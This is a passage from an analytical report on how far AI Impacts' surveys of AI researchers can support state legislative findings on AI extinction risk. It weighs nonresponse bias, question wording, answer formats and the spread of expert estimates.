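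The state cannot meet this objection by pointing to the number of replies. A large sample reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't help if the people who answer are unrepresentative. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed out about ten million mock ballots, got more than two million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidency, but Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 2,778 respondents for 2023, so its claim that the 2024 wave was the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time cannot be right, and a state should not copy it into its findings.

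### Thresholds for an acceptable response rate

The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets standards for federal statistics, tells federal agencies to check for nonresponse bias whenever a survey's response rate is below 80 percent. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who did not answer hold different views from those who did. A lower rate does not mean the survey has failed, and the standard does not apply to private research groups.

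The 2000 edition of the *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, the chapter on surveys in the federal judges' handbook, repeated older federal guidelines that called for closer scrutiny when the response rate was below 75 percent, and for real caution about any precise statement when it was below 50 percent. The 2011 edition still describes 80 percent as desirable, but adds that surveys with high and low response rates have often produced similar results. If a developer quotes the older thresholds, the state will probably quote the newer edition.

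A commenter called lilly, replying to an AI Impacts post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that two medical journals ask for much higher response rates, above 60 percent for *JAMA* and above 65 percent for the *BMJ*. AI Impacts prefers to compare ESPAI with other mass surveys. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26 percent and an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. ESPAI's 15 percent is normal by that standard, but the comparison shows only that other surveys have the same problem.

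The state's best support comes from Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, who in 2008 combined 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias, for example by checking answers against official records. They found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of its bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, so a survey could be accurate about one subject and badly wrong about another. However, most of the surveys they studied had much higher response rates than ESPAI, so their finding is weaker support for a survey with a response rate of 10 or 15 percent.

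The bias that non-response adds to a survey percentage equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference between the percentages for respondents and non-respondents. If 38 percent of respondents but only 28 percent of non-respondents would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, a survey with an 80 percent response rate would overstate the true share by 2 points. With a 15 percent response rate, it would overstate the share by 8.5 points. If the two groups would answer alike, the bias is zero at any response rate.

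### What the missing answers could hide

In 2023, 38 percent of the 2,704 people who answered the HLMI question, or about 1,030 researchers, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses. The true share among everyone contacted would be about 6 percent if none of the people who did not answer would have given 10 percent or more, and about 91 percent if all of them would have. The range is slightly wider for the 2024 wave. According to Portfolio, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance on the three extinction questions combined, and the response rate was 10 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent.

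These ranges are accurate, but they are too strict a test. The Supreme Court could use the same method in *Turner* because two-thirds of the television stations had replied. Even if a survey met the 80 percent standard for response rates and 58 percent of respondents gave some answer, the true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 46 to 66 percent, so the survey could not prove that a majority held that view.

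The bottom of the range is still useful to a state because it requires no assumption about the people who did not answer. About 1,030 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A developer can still say that these researchers are a minority of the field.

A more realistic test is to calculate how much more likely worried researchers would have to be to respond for the true median to be below 5 percent. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents to the HLMI question gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median stays at 5 or above as long as at least half of researchers would give such an answer. Suppose exactly half of the people on the mailing list were worried in this sense. If 17.4 percent of them responded and 12.6 percent of the others did, the overall response rate would be 15 percent,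 and 58 percent of respondents would be worried. So if worried researchers were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the true median was below 5 percent.

The 2024 median of 10 percent is much more fragile. The response rate was 10 percent, and 51 percent of respondents gave an answer of 10 percent or more. Even if only half of all researchers would answer that way, the survey would produce the same 51 percent if 10.2 percent of them responded and 9.8 percent of the other half did, a ratio of about 1.04. No survey could rule out a difference that small, so a state should not present 10 percent as the typical AI researcher's view.

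The table shows how the shares would change under different assumptions. In each column, "worried" people are those whose answers were at or above that column's threshold.

| How likely worried researchers were to respond | 2023, HLMI question, at least 5% | 2023, HLMI question, at least 10% | 2024, extinction questions, at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely as others | 67% | 48% | 61% |
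| Equally likely (the published result) | 58% | 38% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 32% | 17% | 26% |

Even if researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome in 2023 were three times as likely to respond as others, they would still be about one in six of all researchers in the field. Nonresponse could easily make the median wrong, but serious worry would be rare only if the bias were very large.

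### People who opened the survey and left

AI Impacts argues that people put off by questions about extinction would have quit when they reached them, and that very few did. In the 2023 wave, 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, was answered by 90 percent. The century question had only 655 answers because only a random quarter of respondents saw it.

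AI Impacts also calculated a worst case, in which the least worried 5 percent of respondents quit before the end and the least worried 5 percent of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5 percent.

The calculation leaves out people who opened the survey and answered nothing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 492 of them in 2023, about 15 percent of everyone who opened it. If all 492 would have given less than 5 percent on the HLMI question, the share giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would drop below 5 percent. That assumption is extreme, because these people could see only the first three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Many probably left because they were busy. AI Impacts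 describes the possible bias from this group as small, but in the worst case it is large enough to change the headline result.

The HLMI question had a perfect completion rate because respondents could not continue without answering it. Someone who thought the question meaningless had to enter numbers or leave. Few people left, but some of those who stayed may have entered numbers they did not believe.

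The argument from low dropout doesn't work for every wave. In 2022, 27 percent of respondents did not finish. In 2024, 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis, but only 1,489 answered an extinction question. If the other 91 had all answered below 10 percent, the share giving at least 10 percent would have been 48 percent instead of 51, and the median would probably have fallen from 10 percent to close to 5, since hardly anyone in 2023 answered between 5 and 10.

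### Whether worried researchers were keener to answer

Far more people never opened the survey than opened it and left. AI Impacts' main defence is that its invitation was vague, so recipients had no obvious reason to let their level of worry decide whether they answered. The emails linked to earlier surveys, but according to AI Impacts, the linked summaries did not put extinction first.

This defence was stronger in 2023 than in 2024. In 2023, authors from the four new venues, who were less likely to know the survey, answered much as the others did. By 2024 the survey's extinction figures had been in the news for two years, and AI Impacts invited authors from the same six venues as the year before, many of whom had probably been invited then too.

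Some people recognised the survey. Grace reports that a few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation. In 2024, four respondents named her in their written comments. These numbers are tiny among thousands of respondents, but others may have recognised the survey without saying so.

In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the danger of AI. Each logo combination got a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before reminders. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Similar response rates also do not prove that the same kinds of people responded, because a MIRI logo could have attracted worried researchers and put off an equal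 number of sceptics.

In 2024 the team added a link that let people explain why they were declining. Only 12 did so, and two of them cited their opinions about AI risk research. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI, and the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Grace thinks such objectors might be at most about 10 percent of non-respondents. If they were 10 percent, all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, and everyone else who did not answer resembled the respondents, the 2023 share giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 53 percent, and the median would still be 5. But the same assumptions would lower the 2024 share giving at least 10 percent from 51 to about 46 percent, which is less than half.

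### Comparing respondents with everyone else

The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. According to the article's abstract, "most groups responded at similar rates", but its appendix shows some substantial differences. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

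These gaps would distort the extinction figures only if the groups also held different opinions. Most did not, since employer and citation count made little difference to the answers. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about one in ten of either group. Even if the share of women giving extinction at least a 10 percent chance were 20 points lower than the share of men, correcting for the women who did not answer would change the overall result by less than one point. Correcting for Asia might raise the estimates, because respondents who had studied there gave higher ones.

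This is good evidence that the sample is not badly skewed by job, sex, seniority or region. But the team could not look up non-respondents' opinions about extinction, and two professors with the same job and citation count can disagree completely about it. A judge who asked for evidence that nonresponse did not distort the results would get evidence about people's backgrounds, but the developer's objection is about their beliefs.

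### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts' best reply is that among respondents with no particular interest in AI risk, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. These respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. They are unlikely to have spent 16 minutes on a survey because of an interest in extinction risk.

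A separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Only 10.3 percent of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them had given at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, 53 percent of the other respondents would have done so too. Committed campaigners therefore cannot explain the 2023 median of 5 percent.

The reply does not rule out weaker kinds of selection. A researcher who has thought little about the subject may still have a vague feeling that AI is dangerous, or that talk of danger is silly, and that feeling could affect whether she opens the email. The test compares respondents only with each other, so it cannot show whether respondents who had thought little about the subject resemble nonrespondents who had also thought little about it.

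The 2026 Harvard poll, in which a self-selected audience gave far higher estimates than ESPAI's respondents, shows how the test can fail. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant correlation between attendees' prior familiarity with arguments about AI risk and their estimates before the talk. Newcomers were about as worried as people who had read a lot, so comparing them with everyone else would not have revealed that the audience as a whole was very different from the wider public. Because only 16 people in the poll had little or no familiarity, this is a warning about the method and not proof that ESPAI has the same fault.

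### What self-selection did at Harvard

The Harvard poll also shows that a high response rate does not correct for a self-selected audience. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, discuss the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 129 of them (about 72 percent) answered the poll before the talk. The published comparison uses the 89 people, about half of those present, who answered both before and after. Both rates are several times ESPAI's, but the important selection happened when people decided to attend.

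The poll's extinction question was worded differently from ESPAI's, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the audience. Another question is easier to compare because Soares and his co-author, Greg Kestin, copied it exactly from a 2023 public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched attendees agreed, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The polls were up to three years apart, and opinions may have changed in that time, but the people who chose to attend were clearly more worried than the other groups who read the same sentence.

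ESPAI's respondents were probably much less self-selected than the Harvard audience. ESPAI sent researchers an unsolicited email about AI progress and, in 2023, offered them $50, while the Harvard audience spent an evening hearing about a book with extinction in its title. A developer who compared the two directly would be exaggerating ESPAI's selection problem. The Harvard poll still suggests that interest in a subject can affect who answers questions about it.

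Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at roughly half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are overrepresented. A state therefore could not rely on the interviews to fill the gap in the 2024 wave, which probably underrepresents researchers at these companies. A court could give weight to the interviews as proof that some insiders are very worried, but not as a measure of how many are.

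### How large the bias could plausibly be

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, lilly argued that unconcerned researchers had probably ignored the survey, and that with a 15 percent response rate nobody could rule this out. Roughly 40 percent of respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similar. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer, the true share would be about 20 percent.

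Christiano thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausible, and would have been surprised even by a twofold one. The invitation was about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious reason for opinions about risk to affect responses so strongly. He also thought that if an opinion only loosely related to the invitation could double someone's chance of answering, many other opinions and traits should have similarly large effects, which they cannot all have at once. The largest differences he saw between demographic groups were about 1.5 to 1. He therefore guessed that the 40 percent might really be 30 or 50.

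Christiano's guess is reasonable, but a ratio of 1.5 would still push the 2023 median on the HLMI question below 5 percent, since 1.4 is enough to do so. He also admitted that he had little evidence, and he inferred the likely effect of opinions from the effects of job and seniority, which may be different. But his argument strongly supports the claim he was defending, that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk.

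People who claim that the non-respondents are unconcerned have no better evidence. When Grace asked where lilly got the view that many researchers seemed unconcerned, lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors. A developer's expert who testified that the 85 percent who did not answer think AI is safe would also need to explain how he knows.

The bias could also make ESPAI's estimates too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Those researchers may not be optimistic about safety, though, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may fear it more. People who think AI is too dangerous to work on may also have left the field and so not been invited to take the survey, which a perfect response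 rate would not fix.

Christiano also argued that nonresponse is less of a problem for comparisons over time. If worried researchers are always somewhat more likely to answer, the error is similar in each wave, and a change in the results still reflects a change in opinion. That holds only if this tendency stays the same, and the response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 percent on the three extinction questions rose from about 47 to 51 percent. If worried researchers' likelihood of answering, relative to that of other researchers, had grown by a factor of about 1.2, that alone could explain the whole rise. A state that cites the increase as proof of growing alarm would be open to this objection.

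Better data would help more than further argument. lilly proposed writing to a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. Grace answered that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate, though lilly doubted the drop was more than chance. AI Impacts accepts that it could pay some people much more than $50 and measure the effect on the answers. The 2011 *Reference Guide* describes a cheaper check, comparing early respondents with those who answered only after several reminders, on the theory that late respondents are more like people who never answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not include that comparison in its review of participation bias. If AI Impacts kept the dates of the replies, it could still make the comparison for the 2023 wave, and a legislature could ask for the result before relying on the survey.

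## How question wording and answer format change the number

Even if every researcher on the mailing list had replied, the results would still depend on how AI Impacts presented its questions. Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. Within ESPAI, different wordings have changed the extinction answers by a few percentage points, and different answer formats have changed some answers much more. In a separate experiment on college graduates, a different answer format lowered the median estimate of AI extinction risk from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

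### Extinction and disempowerment

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 results, released in January 2024, as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts' three direct questions combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, so none of them asked for the chance of extinction alone. A researcher who thinks people will survive but permanently lose control of their future could answer 5 percent while putting the chance of extinction at zero.

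Specialists make the same mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reports that researchers gave a mean "extinction risk within 100 years" of 14.4 percent. That figure seems to be the mean answer to the century question, which also covers disempowerment. AI Impacts added to the confusion when it titled the section of its journal article that reports these answers "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

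Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that the question combined extinction with disempowerment to cover scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. She lists this wording among the survey's weaknesses, because nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and "there is some evidence that the fraction is low". Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She adds that the two halves of the question may bring different causes to mind, such as an engineered virus for extinction and people gradually handing over decisions to machines for disempowerment.

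Other polls cannot supply a separate estimate of disempowerment. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated extinction alone, but they were not ESPAI's respondents, so subtracting one group's median from the other's would not give that estimate.

Grace says that for many purposes the distinction between extinction and severe disempowerment doesn't matter, and on one legal point she is probably right. A judge who accepts that a state may try to prevent extinction would surely accept that it may try to prevent a permanent loss of human control. But "severe disempowerment" has no clear boundary. One respondent might count a world in which machines run the economy and people live comfortably, while another might count only something like slavery. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel answered a more definite question, about an event that kills at least 50 people or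 does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Anyone could check in 2051 whether it had happened. California's SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by casualties and dollar damage, so the panel's question is closer to the statute than ESPAI's is.

A state can avoid most of this trouble by quoting the whole question in its findings. The finding would be longer and less frightening, but a developer could not call it false.

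### What respondents had to assume

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear AI, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

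He is right about the HLMI question, which is conditional on HLMI existing. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that HLMI will exist, and a 10 percent chance that it will be extremely bad if it does. Her overall estimate of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI is 5 percent, but she would correctly enter 10. A state that quotes the HLMI answers without the condition overstates her overall estimate.

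The objection matters little for the other three questions, which do not mention HLMI. In 2023, their medians were no lower than the HLMI question's. Respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, which also suggests that the condition makes little difference for most of them.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions don't specify how extinction would happen, or what the AI could do and when. AI Impacts can answer part of this objection, because the control question includes a broad mechanism and the century question includes a deadline. But no respondent got a question with both, and none of the questions describes an AI system in any detail.

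Neither critic discusses what respondents expected governments to do, which is the assumption that matters most to a legislature. A researcher who answered 5 percent may have assumed that strict laws would arrive in time. If so, her estimate of the risk without those laws, which is the number a legislature needs, would be higher. The Harvard poll in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to its version of the question, probably so that people would picture AI development that nobody slows down. ESPAI has no such instruction, so neither side can tell what government action the researchers assumed.

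### A part that scored higher than the whole

In 2023 the median answer to the general question, about "future AI advances" causing catastrophe, was 5 percent. The median answer to the control question, about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, was 10 percent. The control median should be no higher than the general one, since any catastrophe that happens because people cannot control an advanced AI is also one that AI advances have caused. The general question also covers other catastrophes, such as one in which terrorists use an obedient AI to design a virus. A person who put loss of control at 10 percent and all AI causes together at 5 percent would be contradicting herself.

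AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent only one of the questions, so the gap is between different groups of people, and luck could account for some of it. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent on the general question and 51 percent on the control question. With 1,321 and 661 people in the two groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten. The 2022 survey probably showed the same pattern, which would make luck a weaker explanation. The FAQ lists the 2022 medians as 5, 5 and 10 percent without labels, apparently in the same order as the 2023 medians.

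Different researchers answered each question, but that doesn't fully excuse the inconsistent medians, because random assignment makes one group's answers a good guide to what another would have said. AI Impacts relies on this too. It argues that if some researchers see at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe within a century, and others see at least a 5 percent chance from one particular cause, the whole group must see at least a 5 percent chance from all causes at any time. By the same reasoning, the median for the question about inability to control AI implies that the whole group sees at least a 10 percent chance from all causes. Yet the researchers who were asked about all causes at any time gave a median of 5 percent. The argument fails because it assumes that wording doesn't affect the answers, and here it did.

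A plainer claim survives. In every wording that AI Impacts tried in 2023, at least half the respondents gave 5 percent or more.

Some respondents may have misread the control question as asking how likely a catastrophe is if people cannot control AI, which would justify a higher number. Others may have thought that being unable to control advanced AI is itself a form of disempowerment. AI Impacts tried to catch such misreadings by interviewing a few test respondents, who thought aloud as they answered, but a few interviews would not catch them all.

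Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offer another explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually makes an event seem more probable because it brings more evidence to mind. In their research, one group put the chance that a randomly chosen death has a natural cause at 58 percent on average. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22, 18 and 33 percent add up to 73. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may raise estimates in the same way, by reminding respondents of arguments and films that "future AI advances" does not bring to mind.

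In the mortality study, no single cause got a higher estimate than the 58 percent for all natural causes, so ESPAI's result is more extreme. But Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already found professionals giving a part a higher estimate than the whole. Some forecasting experts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and others estimated the chance that this would happen and Russia would invade Poland. The first group's estimate was 0.14 percent and the second's was 0.47 percent. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent the error, even on a subject close to the experts' own work. The figures come from *odds guessing experiment* (2008), a blog post that took them from a slide presentation with no account of its methods.

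The century question gives some support to this account. Adding a deadline narrows the question without adding a story, so it should lower the answers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent did fall, from 47 percent to 41 percent. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

### The same people, two different averages

There is another gap in the 2023 answers, which random assignment cannot explain. Nearly everyone answered the HLMI question, and the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9 percent. About half of them, chosen at random, also answered the general question, and their mean there was 16.2 percent. Because they were chosen at random, their mean on the HLMI question must have been close to 9 percent.

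Extinction is surely an extremely bad outcome, so it's hard to see how extinction or disempowerment could be almost twice as likely as all extremely bad outcomes combined. A respondent could consistently give both answers if they thought that losing control to benevolent machines would be only fairly bad, or if they expected a catastrophe from AI that falls short of HLMI. But probably few researchers hold either view strongly enough to explain a 7-point gap.

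The answer format is a more likely cause. On the HLMI question, respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, four of which were not extremely bad. Naming those four strengthens the case for B in Tversky and Koehler's formula, which lowers the probability given to A. The general question named only the catastrophe, so respondents had to think of the alternatives themselves.

AI Impacts' four question variations produced similar medians but not similar means, although AI Impacts says they "all got similar answers". A developer's expert would point to the means. The expert could also use the published answers to count how many respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes overall.

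Even the agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts calls the HLMI answers another check on researchers' views, but each person answered both questions in one sitting, with the direct extinction question near the end. Someone who had already entered 5 percent may have entered it again for consistency. The team took one precaution about order by having half the respondents consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction in the survey.

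### Round numbers

Respondents rarely give an extinction risk between 5 and 10 percent, so the median on the general question could double between 2023 and 2024 with little change in opinion. Similarly, in 2023 the control question's median was double the general question's, although the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent differed by only 4 points. For a lawyer comparing two wordings or two years, the share of respondents above a threshold is therefore a better guide than the median.

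Respondents may also not mean round numbers literally. A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely but not impossible may have no specific number in mind and choose 5 percent because it seems small. If enough of those who answer 5 percent believe the chance is closer to 0.01 percent, the median of 5 percent overstates the risk that researchers perceive.

AI Impacts has two good replies to the objection that an answer of 5 percent may stand for a much smaller chance. First, someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Second, many respondents gave much larger numbers, which can't all be clumsy attempts to write tiny ones. The 2024 results strengthen the second reply. Portfolio reports that 26 percent of respondents gave at least a 25 percent chance, and it would be odd if those respondents saw a very large risk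 while those with the next-highest answers saw almost none.

These replies refute the claim that respondents rounded up a tiny number, but many respondents may still have had no number in mind until the survey required one. They may have used the percentage scale to express how worried they were, with 5 meaning "a little" and 25 meaning "quite a lot". Their answers would then show who was more worried, but not how likely they thought the outcome was.

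### Percentages and odds

The best evidence for that worry comes from Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament. Alongside it, they surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, close to the 3 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave.

The team then showed people from the same sample ten examples of known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median for extinction by AI was now 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

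The AI estimate fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. A developer would tell the judge that whether the harm looked real or conjectural depended on the answer format.

The experiment doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is the right answer, or even that the graduates believed it. They had just read that a baby's chance of becoming president is 1 in 10 million, and their median answer was only a third of that. The list of examples may have pulled their answers down, just as a percentage scale, which people normally use for numbers between 1 and 99, may have pushed answers up. The team also changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so we can't tell which one affected the answers. A follow-up could easily test them separately by showing one group the tiny odds and asking for percentages, and showing another group only everyday examples, such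 as the roll of a die, and asking for odds.

The more important unknown is whether AI researchers would react the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discusses the experiment and suggests that researchers' knowledge of AI and quantitative training may make them less susceptible. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, thought the same of superforecasters. Another commenter replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still matter. If researchers' answers fell by two orders of magnitude, 5 percent would become 1 in 2,000, which a legislature could still take very seriously as a risk of human extinction. If they fell by six, it would become 1 in 20 million, which few judges would call a real danger.

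Grace also replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that a lower number is not necessarily more reliable. Both points are right, so a developer could not justifiably tell the court that AI researchers "really" believe in a risk of one in millions. But the state could not justifiably say that researchers would have given the same answers in any format, because nobody has tried the other format on them.

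Her other reply is that if the effect is real and lasting, people who think more about AI risk should meet more examples of rare events and lower their estimates. In ESPAI, the respondents who had thought most about the subject did not give lower numbers. This is weak evidence against the idea that the estimates are a beginner's mistake that reflection would correct, since worry may have led those respondents to think about the subject.

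AI Impacts could largely settle how answer format affects the estimates by randomly assigning some respondents in its next survey to answer in odds. Until it does, developers will certainly quote its article's statement that, if unimportant changes to a question produce large changes in the answers, "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide".

### Dates that move with the question

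AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked in two ways when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability of HLMI by each. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

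Someone with a settled view of the future would give the same forecast whether asked when an event will reach a given probability or how probable it is by a given year. In 2023, the group given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the group given fixed years put it 34 years away. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is not an accident of one sample.

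The gap is even larger between the 2023 forecasts for when machines could do all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116). An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The team points to some differences between the questions that may have mattered. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers in turn, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations, which would be another example of unpacking.

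A third method gave a result close to that of the tasks question. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas had covered during their careers, and extrapolated from their answers. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. That makes the occupations forecast look like the outlier, although the extrapolation ignores any change in the speed of progress.

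A lawyer should check the wording before citing this gap from a secondary source. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap as an example of framing effects but describes HLMI as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's older poll, whereas ESPAI's requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under the easier definition, the gap would not be strange, since machines could do most professions long before they could do all occupations.

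AI Impacts defends its dates mainly by arguing that the trend doesn't depend on the framing. Even the longer of the 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the 37 years from both framings combined in 2022. This defence holds, and it also applies to the extinction questions. As with nonresponse, a distortion that stays the same from wave to wave doesn't spoil the comparison between waves. A state can use the comparison as evidence of the direction of opinion, but not of the size of the risk.

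Some ESPAI answers hardly change with the wording. In 2023 the team gave half the respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about bias, before asking how much priority society should give the field. The example made no difference. As far as wording is concerned, the result that 70 percent wanted more priority for safety research is therefore a steadier basis for a legislative finding than any of the extinction medians.

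### Questions for a cross-examiner

If Grace testified for a state, a competent opponent would probably ask her most of the following.

- **How much of your 10 percent is extinction?** She has already written that she doesn't know and that the share may be low. A state that has used the word "extinction" alone in its findings will have a bad afternoon.
- **What does "severe disempowerment" mean, and did your respondents agree about it?** The questionnaire has no definition, so she could point only to the interviews in which people thought aloud.
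- **Do researchers put the risk at 5 percent or 10 percent?** The honest answer is that the number depends on which question they saw, and that at least half gave 5 percent or more to every version in 2023.
- **Why did the same people give an average of 9 percent to one question and 16 percent to another?** She could say that the questions differ, but she would then have trouble calling one a check on the other.
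- **Did respondents assume that governments would regulate AI, or that they wouldn't?** Nobody told them, and nobody asked.
- **What would the median have been if you had asked for "1 in X"?** She cannot know. She can say that the one group to try that format were not AI researchers, and that they had just read a list of very rare events.
- **Did anyone have to explain how they reached their number?** Dietterich complained that respondents did not have to back up their predictions, and van Erven, who did answer, could appear as a witness for the developer.

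The state's lawyer would also ask the developer's expert whether any experiment has shown that AI researchers' estimates fall sharply when they answer in odds. None seems to have. The lawyer would ask which format gives the true probability and how the expert knows. The lawyer would also ask why, if wording makes surveys unreliable, the developer is relying on the UCL poll, in which researchers could name only one worry.

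## What a median means when answers differ by orders of magnitude

Even if wording had no effect and every ESPAI respondent gave an honest estimate, the state would still have to explain what its headline figure summarises, because the estimates differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A median of 10 percent could come from a group in which everyone answers about 10 percent, or from one in which nearly half see little danger and a quarter see a great deal. AI Impacts found something closer to the second.

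### How far apart the answers are

Portfolio reports that 26 percent of respondents gave at least a 25 percent chance on the three extinction questions in the 2024 wave. The upper quartile, which separates the highest quarter of answers from the rest, was therefore about 25 percent. Portfolio does not give the lower quartile, so a state that wants to describe the whole spread needs AI Impacts' own paper.

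VentureBeat, quoting the 2023 paper, reports that one in ten participants gave at least a 25 percent chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction. The 26 percent from 2024 doesn't show that extreme worry more than doubled in a year, because the 2023 figure probably comes from the HLMI question, which had a mean of only 9 percent. The 2024 figure comes from the direct extinction questions, which drew higher answers in 2023 too.

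The answers in the 2022 forecasting tournament were further apart. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give the quartiles for AI-caused extinction by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts' median was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, a 48-fold difference. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, their upper quartile was 1 percent, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the chart.

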